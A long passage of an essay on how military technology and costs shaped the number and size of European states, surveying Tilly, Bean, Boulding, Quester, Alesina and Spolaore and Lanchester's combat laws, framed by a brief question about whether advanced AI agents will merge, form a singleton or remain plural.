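# Military technology and the number and size of states, and what the history suggests about advanced AI agents

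## The question: why the number of independent powers changes

Economic historians and political scientists study how far the weapons of a period determine how many independent powers can exist in a region and how large each will be. The best-known argument, about medieval and early modern Europe, is that stone castles let minor lords defy their kings until siege guns that only kings could afford made the castles useless. Europe did go from a great many political units to a few, but writers disagree about how many there were, when the number fell, and whether weapons had much to do with it. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, namely whether capable AI agents will end up as one power or remain many.

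### How many states Europe had

Most of the figures in circulation for the number of independent powers in Europe come from Charles Tilly, the American sociologist known for the line "war made the state, and the state made war". He gave about 500 for the year 1500 in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, a volume he edited in 1975, and some years later a much lower figure for 1492 in *European Revolutions, 1492-1992*. Further estimates of his appear in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), an essay on a history site; Stuurman's *A Millennium of European State Formation* (1995), a review of Tilly's main book; and *War Did Make States* by Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), a statistical test of his theory. The historian David Reynolds, in a passage of *The Long Shadow* reproduced on the blog thingfinder (2022), dates the start of the decline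 three centuries later.

| Count | Earlier date | Units | Later date | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly, 1975 volume | 1500 | about 500 | 1900 | about 25 |
| Tilly, in Merchants and Mechanics | 1490 | 80 to 500 | 1890 | about 30 |
| Tilly, in Stuurman | 900–1000 | over 1,000 | 20th century | about 30 |
| Tilly, in Cederman and colleagues | 1500 | 200 | 1918 | 25 |
| Tilly, *European revolutions* | 1492 | some 200 | 1992 | about 35 |
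| Reynolds, in thingfinder | 1800 | some 500 | 1900 | about 20 |

The modern figures agree fairly well, with small differences that mostly reflect the year chosen, but the early figures vary widely. Europe lost a little over half its states if the number fell from 80 to 35, but 96 per cent if it fell from 500 to 20. Tilly's population figures give a rough check on which early count he used. He gave the average state in 1490 about 300,000 inhabitants, and elsewhere he put Europe's population in 1500 at 56 million. Dividing that population among 500 states gives 112,000 people each, and dividing it among 80 gives 700,000. Only a count near 200 comes close to his average.

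The range from 80 to 500 comes less from missing records than from differing definitions of a state. The Holy Roman Empire is the hard case. It covered most of central Europe under an elected emperor and lasted until 1806, but the bishops, dukes, abbots and town councils within it governed more or less as they pleased. Germany alone had 69 free cities in 1490. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, counts a unit as a state if no foreign power occupies it, it can tax, and it does not share a ruler with another unit. He therefore counts Worms as a state from 1184 and Lübeck from 1226, when each won the right to collect its own taxes and tolls, even though the emperor had a legal claim over both cities.

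A different counting rule can even turn a fall in the number of states into a rise. Counting by legal overlordship gives one state in Germany in 1800 and about forty in 1815, after Napoleon's wars had ended the Empire and left a loose confederation. Counting by control of soldiers and taxes gives several hundred in 1800 and the same forty or so in 1815. Reynolds's figure of 500 units as late as 1800 makes sense only under the second rule. The choice of rule also matters for any argument about weapons, because if hundreds of small units still existed in 1800, the siege guns of the 1450s cannot have removed them. Cederman and colleagues agree that Europe consolidated most dramatically after the French Revolution.

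The large kingdoms raise the opposite problem, since a kingdom counted as one state could contain lords who were largely independent. The great magnates of 1490 ran their own territories and sometimes refused royal orders. Abramson therefore treats Brittany, Provence and Toulouse as separate states until the French crown absorbed them. *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state* describes how historians have lost confidence in an older view, which influenced both Max Weber and Tilly, that a coercive, tax-collecting state subdued reluctant elites early in the modern period. A count of about 80 probably overstates how much control several kings had.

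Some changes in the number of states had nothing to do with war. The county of Nassau, on the river Lahn, appears in Abramson's data as one state in 1160. Two brothers divided it in 1255, and the northern half split into three in 1303, which made four states without an invasion. One of the northern three then conquered the other two, in 1328 and 1394. A theory of weapons might explain the conquests, but it would explain little about the divisions, which followed from the custom of sharing land among sons.

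### The terms

A *polity* is any self-governing political unit that controls its own armed force, from a castle lordship to an empire. The term avoids the argument over which medieval units count as states. A lord on the Rhine with one fortified tower and the men to hold it could be a polity. The European Union has its own laws and budget, but it is not a polity because its members keep their own armies. Around 1992, Tilly thought that sovereignty was already moving up to the European Community, and that a unified armed force would turn this movement into "an inverted avalanche".

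*Consolidation* is a change towards fewer, larger independent units, by conquest, inheritance or agreement. France is the usual example. Until about 1200, royal institutions worked fully only in the Île-de-France, the district around Paris. The king then conquered Normandy, Anjou and Poitou from the king of England, and over the following century the crown added almost all the other large principalities through war, marriage and inheritance.

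*Plurality* is the lasting coexistence of several independent units. It can survive a great deal of consolidation, as it did when Europe went from some 200 units to 25. Cederman and colleagues point out that if conquest always made further conquest easier, the process should have ended in one empire, as it did in China and nearly did in Europe under Napoleon and Hitler. They argue that Europe stayed plural because threatened states armed themselves, copied their enemies' methods, formed alliances or sheltered behind difficult terrain. These responses could fail, and Cederman and colleagues describe the resulting balances as vulnerable to new weapons.

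*Scale economies in force* exist when a larger unit gets more military strength per unit of resources than a smaller one. In the first decade of the eighteenth century France had 400,000 soldiers and England barely more than a fifth of that, but this shows a scale economy only if France also got more strength for each coin it spent. *Merchants and Mechanics*, in its account of Tilly, gives a simple geometric argument for expecting such an advantage. A state's resources grow roughly with its area, while the cost of defending it grows with the length of its border. A square territory ten kilometres on a side has 100 square kilometres to tax and 40 kilometres of border. Four such territories have 160 kilometres of border in total. Joined into one large square they have 80, so the same taxes pay for twice as many soldiers per kilometre of border.

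The geometry is sound, but the premise about resources is doubtful for much of European history, because wealth did not follow area. According to Abramson, Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Where soldiers were for sale, a state's wealth mattered more than its area, since a rich city could hire the soldiers it lacked and buy the same guns as a king.

The *offence–defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If a garrison that costs 1,000 florins a year can hold off any army that costs less than 5,000, the balance favours defence. Stone walls gave defenders roughly this kind of advantage. A besieger who could not break them had to starve the defenders out, while his own men foraged for food, fell ill in dirty camps and risked attack by a relieving army. By the middle of the fifteenth century cannon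 could break the walls, as French guns did in the campaign of 1450–53 that drove the English out of Normandy and Aquitaine.

Easier attack does not necessarily lead to larger states. If cannon had been cheap enough for every lord, each could have knocked down his neighbour's walls, and a king would have had no special advantage from them. For cannon to favour large kingdoms, they had to make attack easier, and either the means of attack or the means of a new defence had to be out of reach for small powers. Tilly and the economist Richard Bean both argued that the rising cost of war put such means out of their reach.

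### Winning, surviving and merging

Writers on this subject easily conflate three claims: that larger forces win battles, that larger states outlive smaller ones, and that independent units gain by joining together. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Strength in battle is only one of the things that determine whether a state survives. In the Hundred Years' War, English armies won at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt, but England still lost nearly all its land in France. *Merchants and Mechanics* gives more weight to the French ability to withstand sieges than to anything that happened in the field. England around 1700 could not have matched the French army on land, but it did not have to, because the Channel protected it and the Netherlands, Austria and Prussia were among its allies. A state's survival also depends on how often others attack it, who comes to its aid, its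 terrain and, for a monarchy, what happens when the ruler dies.

Abramson finds that large European states disappeared more often than small ones between 1100 and 1790, while Cederman and colleagues find that the great powers grew largely through war. Both can be true if a few kingdoms expanded by fighting while many small cities and principalities survived without expanding.

The claim about joining is different because it concerns what the units themselves had reason to want, and conquest is very weak evidence of that. When the king of France took Normandy, the number of polities fell, but that doesn't show that the Normans were better off or would have agreed to it. Units that could choose provide better evidence, and many of them chose to cooperate while staying separate. The Swabian League, an alliance of southern German towns, raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385,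 an army comparable to that of any major power. Three years later, at Döffingen, a smaller force of allied lords beat the League. The towns had some forty commissioners with the League's army, which could not manoeuvre without their consent.

Merging would have given the towns at Döffingen a single commander, who could have moved faster. They knew the drawbacks of divided command and still preferred to keep their own soldiers and their own vote, which suggests that they valued independence for more than its military use. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues more broadly, against Tilly, that for most political actors in Europe, most of the time, the problem institutions had to solve was one of cooperation and coordination. An alliance can give its members part of the strength of a larger state while they remain separate. Voluntary union also had a military drawback,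 because territories that joined by treaty usually kept some autonomy, as Cederman and colleagues note, and so their new ruler could draw less from them than from a conquered province.

### Why the history comes up in discussions of AI

Writers on AI disagree about what would happen in a world with many advanced AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over long periods with little human direction. Some expect these agents to *merge*, which here means joining into one agent with a single agreed set of aims, not just forming an alliance or a trade agreement. Some expect one agent to dominate the rest and become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a *singleton*, a single decision-making power that no rival can resist. Others expect many agents to persist, with conflicts and bargains between them. Merging and the rise of a singleton can occur separately, since one agent could defeat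 all its rivals without any merger, and ten agents could merge into two without producing a singleton.

Both sides appeal to how hard it is to attack and defend. If attack is easy and strength grows faster than resources, a weaker agent has little to gain by holding out and may take whatever terms a stronger one offers. If a small agent can protect itself with modest resources, it can refuse, much as a lord with a good castle could. European history is a natural place to look for evidence because it offers several centuries of cases in which armed units with no effective authority above them faced changes in how hard it was to attack and defend. It is weakest as evidence on merging, because kings had heirs, subjects and customs that they could not simply rewrite, and no two kings could become one ruler with one set of aims. Dynastic marriage was about as close as they came, and even the marriage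 of Ferdinand and Isabella left Castile and Aragon, in Tilly's words, "linked but not merged".

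## Economic theories: how the cost of force could set the size of states

Economists usually explain the size of a firm by its costs. A steelworks has to be large because a blast furnace costs much the same however many customers it has, but it cannot grow without limit because large firms are hard to manage. The economic historian Frederic Lane applied this reasoning to governments, which he treated as businesses that sell protection, whether people want it or not. He argued that violence is cheaper to produce on a large scale, and that competition between suppliers tends to raise its cost. If Lane was right, a change in the cost of force should change the size of states.

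### Bean: war becomes too expensive for small polities

Douglass North and Robert Thomas had argued that Europe's economy could grow steadily only because of institutions that the nation-state brought with it, but they had not explained the nation-state itself. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, tried to explain it by arguing that war became too expensive for small polities between the late Middle Ages and the sixteenth century.

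Bean's account begins with the armoured horseman. He drew on Lynn White, who had traced feudalism to the stirrup and the mounted charge it made possible, a claim that many medievalists have since rejected. But knights were certainly expensive. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, cites an estimate that a knight's horse and armour took roughly the labour of 500 commoners. A king with little cash could not pay wages to many knights, so he relied on lords who owed him mounted service, normally for forty days a year. The lords therefore controlled the soldiers, and each lord could fight a small war of his own.

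From the early fourteenth century foot soldiers began to beat knights, as Flemish infantry did at Courtrai in 1302 and English archers did at Agincourt in 1415. A foot soldier cost far less than a knight, but Spruyt explains why the change could still put small polities at a disadvantage. Infantry won only in large, organised bodies, so the total cost of an army rose even as the cost of each man fell. Commanders also had to pay the men, because they needed them for longer than the forty days of feudal service. Courtrai weakens the argument that infantry favoured large states, because most of the victors were militias from Flemish towns. Cheap infantry gave kings an advantage only once armies had grown beyond what a few towns could raise.

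Siege guns then made older castles vulnerable, and fortresses that could resist the guns cost far more than the walls they replaced. Attack and defence both became more expensive. A ruler could pay for them by taxing his subjects more heavily or by conquering more subjects to tax, and a lord who could do neither lost his independence. Success at either gave a ruler a stronger army, which he could use to take more land.

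Bean's main numerical evidence is royal revenue. In the High Middle Ages the English crown collected perhaps three or four times as much per head, in real terms, as the French crown. By the beginning of the sixteenth century the English lead had shrunk to about a third, so French revenue per head had more than doubled relative to English. In Spain the increase was even steeper. The royal treasury's revenue rose from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504, according to figures Bean takes from the historian Jaume Vicens Vives.

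These figures do not show how much more Europeans were spending on war. By 1470 Castilian nobles had taken over much of the crown's income, and Ferdinand and Isabella recovered part of it in 1480, so some of the Spanish increase was a transfer from lords to the crown. Bean also points out that historians can estimate the size of medieval field armies, but nobody knows how many men the lords and the king left in garrisons. Royal armies may have grown partly because kings took over soldiers whom lords used to keep. That would still be consolidation, but it would not show that war had become more expensive.

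Bean presented the paper to the Economic History Association, where Ringrose and Roehl discussed it alongside two other papers (*Comment on Papers by Reed, deVries, and Bean*, 1973). One of Spruyt's objections to accounts based only on war is that effective government came before the military changes. Historians associated with Joseph Strayer at Princeton found that Norman administration and French royal government were already working well in the thirteenth century. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* places both the change to infantry and the success of siege guns within that war (1337–1453). The French crown had taken Normandy, Anjou and Poitou more than a century before the war ended.

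Economic historians add that trade and towns had been growing since the eleventh century, and that this growth gave rulers the money to hire large armies. In their view, revenue came before expensive war and helped cause it. Bean's figures cannot show whether they are right, because revenue and the cost of war would rise together either way.

There is also some doubt about which military change mattered most. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* suggests that artillery may have transformed sieges only briefly, and that the growth of armies may have had the most far-reaching consequences. Bean's argument can still hold if so, since it requires only that small polities could no longer afford some necessary part of war. He would be wrong if small polities disappeared no faster once war became more expensive, or if most of the kingdoms that grew had not needed the new armies.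 France grew in the thirteenth century without needing them, so expensive war was at most one cause among several.

### An illustration: the fixed cost of defence

A small model shows how dearer war could remove small polities. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and Bean did not use it. Suppose that a polity of N people has to pay a fixed sum F each year for defence, whatever its size, perhaps for a siege train and one modern fortress. Suppose also that people become harder to govern as their number grows, because officials are further away and harder to supervise, so that control costs cN per head. The total cost per head is then:

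F/N + cN

As N grows, each person's share of the fixed cost falls and the cost of control per person rises. The total cost per person is lowest where the two are equal, at N = √(F/c), so a fourfold increase in F doubles the cheapest size. The table uses c = 0.00001 florins and shows the yearly cost per person before and after that increase.

| Population | Cost per head when F is 100,000 florins | Cost per head when F is 400,000 florins |
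|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 4.25 | 16.25 |
| 50,000 | 2.50 | 8.50 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 200,000 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 400,000 | 4.25 | 5.00 |

The population at which defense costs least per head rises from 100,000 to 200,000, but the minimum population a polity needs to defend itself rises much more. If rulers can collect at most 5 florins a head, that minimum rises from about 21,000 to 100,000.

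Better government could also have doubled the cheapest size for a state. If roads and trained clerks cut c to a quarter, √(F/c) doubles, just as it does when F rises fourfold. But the two causes have opposite effects on the lowest possible cost per head, 2√(Fc), which doubles when war becomes four times as expensive and halves when the cost of control falls to a quarter. The growth of royal revenue that Bean reports therefore fits more expensive war better than cheaper government, though only loosely, because kings collected whatever they could, not just what defence required.

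Rulers may not have wanted the cheapest size. In Rosa's *The System of Nation-States*, the best size of a state depends on whether its government aims at efficiency or growth. Suppose a king collects 5 florins a head and wants the largest surplus after paying for defence and control. In the model he does best with 250,000 subjects, whether the fixed cost F is 100,000 or 400,000. A rise in F gives him no new reason to expand, but it bankrupts his smaller neighbours, whose land he can then take. Bean's argument therefore explains why small polities failed more convincingly than it explains why kings wanted more territory, which they had always wanted.

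The model leaves out enemies, so F does not depend on what rivals spend. It also assumes that everyone is equally rich. A city of 25,000 merchants might pay 16 florins a head without much trouble, and several cities could share one siege train through a league. In either case, small polities would survive a high fixed cost.

### Tilly: coercion, capital and the bargain over taxes

Tilly agreed that war became more expensive, but in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* he asked why the same pressure produced so many kinds of state in Europe after 990, and why they later converged on one. In a passage that Duck of Minerva quotes, he thought most explanations ignored how many kinds of state were viable at different times, and wrongly assumed that rulers had set out to build the large, centralised states that resulted.

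In Tilly's account, rulers needed men, weapons, food and money to beat their rivals, and the people who had these things would not give them up without strong pressure or something in return. Rulers built treasuries, tax offices and courts to get these resources, and those organisations became the core of the state. Rulers' methods depended on what the people around them owned. Tilly distinguished *coercion*, the means of using force, from *capital*, the money, goods and credit concentrated mainly in towns.

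In regions with few towns, such as Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia, most wealth consisted of land and peasant labour. Rulers had little cash to tax or borrow, so they took recruits and supplies directly, and they won landlords' help by confirming the landlords' power over the peasants. Tilly called this the coercion-intensive path. It produced large armies and large administrations that were often short of money.

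Northern Italy and the Low Countries had many trading towns, whose merchants could refuse to pay. Governments on this capital-intensive path made contracts with the merchants, borrowed from them, and hired ships and soldiers. Venice and the Dutch Republic had small permanent administrations but fought far larger wars than one would expect from their populations. In return for their money, the merchants kept a say in how governments spent it, and they were reluctant to fund wars that did not help trade.

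England and France had large rural populations as well as strong towns. Their rulers drew soldiers and taxes from the countryside and borrowed from merchants. Tilly called this mixed path *capitalised coercion*.

Rulers on every path had to bargain over taxes, but the bargains differed. Where goods were sold for money in ports and markets, a government could tax them cheaply with a few customs officers, provided that the merchants cooperated. In a village economy, its agents had to assess grain and livestock farm by farm, often with soldiers. Rulers won cooperation by granting assemblies, legal rights, honorific offices and tax exemptions. Resistance also won concessions, sometimes including a recognised right to be consulted about the next tax.

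Lane's arithmetic shows why a merchant might accept such a bargain. A prince who spends 50 on protection and collects 75 in tax makes a profit of 25. A merchant who pays 10 of that tax still has an advantage over foreign competitors who pay their own princes 15 for the same protection. A prince who can protect people cheaply can therefore overcharge them and still be the best supplier available. Tilly went further and compared state-making to a protection racket, because princes often helped create the dangers they protected their subjects from.

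For several centuries no path was clearly the best. Tilly thought the mixed path won because wars grew so large that states needed standing armies, and only states with many rural subjects, plenty of capital and a fairly commercial economy could maintain them. Venice could hire soldiers but had few subjects to recruit when other powers began raising very large armies from their own populations. Russia could conscript peasants but found it harder to borrow. Because the large mixed states determined how wars were fought, the others either copied their institutions or lost power.

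Tilly found it surprising that government became more civilian even as armies drove the expansion of the state. *Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government* (Teng 2012) offers an economic explanation. A larger army needs a larger economy to support it. If each additional road, court or school raises output by less than the one before, the state has to expand its civilian services faster than its army, so the army's share of public spending can fall even while the army grows.

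Tilly and Bean would predict different outcomes for two regions facing the same weapons. In Bean's account, both regions lose their small polities because neither can escape the higher cost. In Tilly's, a rich trading region can keep small states for a long time by hiring soldiers, while a poor one gets a large state that relies on conscription. The political scientist Thomas Ertman, quoted in Duck of Minerva, credits Tilly with loosening the link between the military pressure on a country and the size of its administration. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2012) combines the two ideas in a model where the effect of war depends on its financial cost and on how divided a country was beforehand.

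Spruyt sees a flaw in the protection argument. If subjects simply chose the most efficient protector, ambitious warlords should often have replaced weak kings, yet royal dynasties lasted a long time. If kings prevailed because they were already stronger than other lords, the argument is circular. He also doubts that a shortage of capital had to lead to coercion. Where peasants were numerous, a king might have allied with them against the landlords. The Prussian crown sided with the landlords, but the region's resources did not make that choice necessary.

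Another criticism is that the differences between states may predate the wars. Deborah Boucoyannis, in work that Duck of Minerva describes, doubts that European rulers became much better at raising revenue in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. She also suggests that older institutions may explain why some countries took the mixed path. England's rulers after 1066 inherited a working Anglo-Saxon kingdom, and competition with England helped push Philip Augustus of France into reforms. Bean's figures support her on England. If the English crown really collected three or four times as much per head as the French crown in the High Middle Ages, the two states already differed greatly in strength before the military changes that were supposed to create that difference.

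Examples of war weakening a government are not enough to refute Tilly, because his claim was about the overall course of European history and he expected war's effects to vary with the social setting. It would count against his theory if war and preparation for war had, on balance, weakened central governments over the whole period, or if states rich in only capital or only coercion had kept beating states that combined the two after standing armies became normal. His theory is harder to test than Bean's because a supporter can explain many awkward cases by pointing to local conditions.

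### Boulding: strength falls with distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding emphasized distance, which neither Bean nor Tilly gives much weight. An army far from home needs more wagons, more guards for its supply line and more time to bring up replacements. Its power therefore weakens with distance, at a rate Boulding called the *loss-of-strength gradient*.

Suppose one kingdom has a strength of 100 at its capital and its neighbour has 60, the capitals are 500 kilometres apart, and each army loses 10 units of strength for every 100 kilometres it marches. The stronger army reaches the neighbour's capital with a strength of 50 and cannot take it. The two armies are equally strong 450 kilometres from the stronger kingdom's capital, so the border should settle near there. If better roads halve the loss, the stronger army arrives with 75 and the weaker kingdom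 falls, though neither side has a new weapon. In general, the weaker state is safe as long as the difference in strength between the two capitals is smaller than the strength the stronger army would lose marching from one to the other.

Boulding's gradient helps explain how a weak state can survive next to a strong one without any advantage in fighting. It also implies that transport can have an effect that a historian could easily mistake for the effect of guns. Distance here means the effort of getting somewhere, so a port can be closer than a mountain village a few days' march away. Teng suggests that difficult terrain and long distances kept rivalry mild among the states of pre-modern Southeast Asia.

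The theory would be seriously weakened if small states near a great power survived as often as equally weak ones far away, after accounting for alliances, or if borders stayed the same after a large fall in the cost of moving armies. Historians have to measure the gradient from the movement of troops and supplies, because inferring a steep gradient from a small state's survival would make the theory impossible to refute.

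### Quester: strong attack, larger states

In *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), the political scientist George Quester made the broader claim that political units grow where attack is strong, while small ones keep their independence where defence is strong. His theory depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, whereas Bean's depends on who can afford the means of war.

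Teng connects the two in a formal model of two rival states. If R is the ratio of one state's military capability to the other's, its chance of winning is:

R^m / (R^m + 1)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much a small advantage in fighting effort improves a state's outcome. Teng suggests that m is larger when attackers have the advantage, because a bigger force can then overwhelm a smaller one more easily. A state that makes twice its rival's fighting effort wins two times in three when m is 1 and eight times in nine when m is 3.

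This supports Quester where the rivals are unequal. If they are equal, R is 1 and each has an even chance whatever the value of m. Teng finds that a rise in m then makes both states spend a larger share of output on their armies, because each additional soldier matters more. If one state is already far stronger, a rise in m makes both spend less, because the weaker state has little chance of winning and poses little threat to the stronger. Strong attack can therefore produce an arms race between equals or a secure empire over weak neighbours. Teng takes the two states as given, so the model cannot show how many states would remain after a series of wars.

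One of Teng's historical cases fits Quester's rule poorly. Egypt became one kingdom first, while Mesopotamia kept its separate states for another six centuries. Under Quester's rule, Mesopotamia should have united first because its open country should have made attack easy, while Egypt's enclosed valley should have protected its small states. The likely explanation is that the desert kept outsiders away from Egypt while the river let one ruler reach everyone inside it. Attack was hard across the border but easy within it, and a single measure of how easy attack was in the whole region misses this difference.

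The new fortresses of the sixteenth century offer a more direct test, because Bean and Quester disagree about their effects. The fortresses made defence strong again but were very expensive. Quester's rule implies that the growth of states should have slowed or reversed. Bean's implies that it should have continued, because small polities could not afford the fortresses. Continued consolidation in places that built them would count against Quester, while a lasting recovery of small polities there would count against Bean.

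### Alesina and Spolaore: shared costs and differing preferences

In all these writers' accounts, rulers enlarge states by force. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked how large a country would be if its people could choose. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, their book *The Size of Nations* (2003) weighs economies of scale in public goods against the greater diversity of a larger population. With more taxpayers, each pays less for an army or a court system, but they are less likely to agree on what they want from it.

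In their basic model, people are spread evenly along a line, and their position represents both where they live and what they want. Each country has one government at its midpoint, which costs a fixed amount k to run. People lose an amount a for each unit of distance from their government. In a country of length s, the average distance is s/4, so the total cost per person is k/s + as/4. This has the same form as the illustration of fixed defence costs, with disagreement in place of the cost of control. The size that minimizes the total cost per person is 2√(k/a), which also doubles when k rises fourfold.

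Voters would choose smaller countries than that. People near a border pay the same tax as everyone else for a government that suits them least, so they have an incentive to leave. When border regions can secede and nobody compensates them for staying, the basic model produces about 1.4 times as many countries as the cheapest arrangement would. Rulers who can ignore people near the borders create countries that are too large.

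A larger population can share costs such as defence, so a dangerous world favours large countries, while a safer one lets regions separate at less risk. Alesina and Spolaore use this argument to help explain why the number of countries rose after 1945. The argument fits that period better than medieval Europe, where few people had any choice about their ruler. There, it applies mainly to cities and nobles who could bargain over whom to join.

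Of the theories considered here, only theirs gives independent units a reason to merge willingly. Alliances weaken that reason because they offer part of the saving on defence without the disagreements that come with a shared government. But each ally would like the others to pay. Defence costs should therefore lead to union mainly where allies cannot make one another contribute, or where a divided command would lose the war.

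The theory would be less plausible if regions separated more often as the danger of invasion grew, or if peoples with sharply different preferences united voluntarily as often as peoples with similar ones.

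## Mathematical models of combat: when concentrated force wins and when rivals coexist

Bean's and Quester's arguments are stronger if one large army can beat several small ones with the same total number of soldiers. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, a British car and aircraft engineer, worked out when this should happen, and M. Osipov independently reached similar equations in Russia. Their equations describe a single battle. Economists later modelled rivals who fight repeatedly and have to feed themselves between battles, and in those models a large army's advantage in battle often does not produce a single winner.

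### Lanchester's square and linear laws

Suppose that R red soldiers fight G green soldiers, and that everyone can see and shoot at the enemy. Each red soldier puts r enemies out of action per hour, and each green soldier g. The two armies then shrink at these rates:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

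rR² − gG² = constant

Because this quantity keeps the same sign throughout the battle, its starting value decides the winner. If it is positive, only green's numbers can fall to zero. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and gG² the two sides' fighting strengths. Making every soldier twice as effective doubles an army's strength, but doubling the number of soldiers quadruples it. In MacKay's example, each green soldier is three times as effective as a red one, but red has twice as many soldiers and wins because its strength exceeds green's by four to three.

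The square arises because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more soldiers, so each soldier is less likely to be hit.

Lanchester's linear law applies where one of these advantages is missing. In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, the larger army's extra men wait behind the line, so the rate of loss does not depend on how many there are. If red shells a wood without seeing the green soldiers inside, each shell is likely to hit more of them when the wood contains more, so green's losses are proportional to R × G divided by the area of the wood. If both sides fire blindly, R × G appears in both equations and cancels when one is divided by the other. In both kinds of fighting, rR − gG stays constant (with r and g adjusted for area), and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025)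 likewise applies linear laws to ancient weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

The square law and the linear law give very different results when an army can fight its enemies one at a time. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight two forces of 500 equally good soldiers, one after the other. Under the square law, 866 of the 1,000 survive the first fight (√(1,000² − 500²)) and 707 survive the second (√(866² − 500²)), so they lose 293 soldiers while destroying 1,000. Under the linear law, each side loses one soldier for every one it kills, so 500 survive the first fight and none survive the second.

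Dividing the enemy further helps the large army even more. It would have 866 survivors against four forces of 250, and 949 against ten forces of 100. MacKay gives the general rule that splitting an army into N parts, which the enemy meets one by one, divides its fighting strength by N. But if the two forces of 500 arrive together, the battle is a draw. Under the square law, small armies therefore have a strong reason to fight at the same time and place, which they can do without sharing a ruler.

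Combat with aimed fire does not always follow the square law. MacKay considers a small, very effective force facing a crowd whose extra members mostly serve as targets. Suppose 100 soldiers, each twenty times as effective as an enemy, face 1,000. Under the square law, the crowd has five times the soldiers' strength. In MacKay's model for the early part of such a battle, the crowd has shrunk to 368 by the time the small force is down to 50. The crowd would still win if the rest of the battle followed the square law, but it now has less than three times the small force's strength.

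### Tests against real battles

J. H. Engel published the best-known test of the square law in 1954, using the battle for the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in early 1945. About 73,000 Americans landed to attack some 21,500 Japanese. The law closely matched the daily American figures if each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day and each American put 0.0106 Japanese out of action. The defenders, who fought from tunnels and bunkers, were therefore about five times as effective man for man. The Americans had 3.4 times as many men, which would not have been enough if strength grew only in proportion to numbers, but under the square law this gave them an advantage of more than eleven to one, enough to outweigh the defenders' greater effectiveness.

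*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a later analysis of the same battle that compared three laws. The square law accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the data, the linear law for 90.3 per cent, and a logarithmic law, in which each army's losses depend only on its own size, for 94.1 per cent. The square law fit best, but the others also fit well despite their quite different assumptions, because American strength changed fairly smoothly and almost any smooth curve would come close. Engel also had no daily count of the Japanese troops, so he could check the equations day by day only for the American side.

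Iwo Jima was close to ideal for Lanchester's model. The island was small, the defenders could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, and most of the troops were within range of the enemy. The other two battles that analysts have studied most, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in July 1943, covered far more ground. They also have daily records for both sides.

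To model the Ardennes campaign, Jerome Bracken proposed a more flexible equation in which an army's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and its own numbers raised to a power q. MacKay shows that strength then grows with numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has p = q = 1. Bracken found in 1995 that the linear law fitted the campaign. In 1998 Ronald Fricker used data for the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither law fitted.

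All the simple laws fit Kursk worse. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, dividing the battle into phases and weighting the different kinds of forces did not produce statistically significant correlations. The effectiveness of the two armies seemed to change during the fighting, perhaps because of terrain and changes in tactics. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes, who fitted both Kursk and the Ardennes in 2004, found that many combinations of p and q fit about equally well. A small change in the data or the fitting method can therefore move the best values of p and q a long way, which explains how Bracken and Fricker could reach different answers about the same campaign.

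Part of the difficulty is that an army's size changes little during most battles. An army that loses a tenth of its men in two weeks loses 19 per cent of its strength under the square law and 10 per cent under the linear law, and a change in the weather could easily hide the difference. MacKay adds that accurate records are hard to keep during the continuous slaughter the model assumes, and that good records usually describe a series of smaller engagements.

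Analysts often convert tanks and guns into equivalent soldiers, so that 1,000 troops and 20 tanks worth 30 men each become a force of 1,600. MacKay points out that this defeats the purpose of the model, which squares a force's numbers but not its effectiveness. The conversion includes the tanks' quality in the number that is squared.

Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles gives the result least favourable to Lanchester. MacKay reports values of p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which make strength grow with numbers raised to the power 0.7. If that held within a single battle, the 1,000 soldiers in the earlier example would beat the first force of 500 and have 255 left, but the second force would then destroy them and have 123 left. Splitting an army would then be good tactics, which is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that an outnumbered commander tends to fight only where he has good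 ground or strong walls, so comparing different battles makes numbers look less useful than they would be if everything else were equal.

The square law is therefore a reasonable approximation where most soldiers on both sides can fire at each other, as on a small island. The evidence does not support applying the law to whole campaigns, and gives even less support to the idea that a country with twice the army has four times the power.

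### Contests between rivals

In Lanchester's equations the stronger army always wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used a formula that allows for luck. If two rivals put efforts C₁ and C₂ into a fight, the first has this chance of success:

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Teng's formula for two states is the same equation, with R standing for C₁/C₂. Economists call it a *contest success function*, and they use it for lawsuits and election campaigns as well as wars. p₁ can be either the first state's chance of winning everything or its share of a divided prize, such as the land on its side of a border.

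The exponent m is decisiveness, as in Teng's model. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls it the "mass effect parameter", and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less to a side's chances than the one before. When m is 3, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the side's effort reaches about 79 per cent of its enemy's, which gives it a one-in-three chance of winning.

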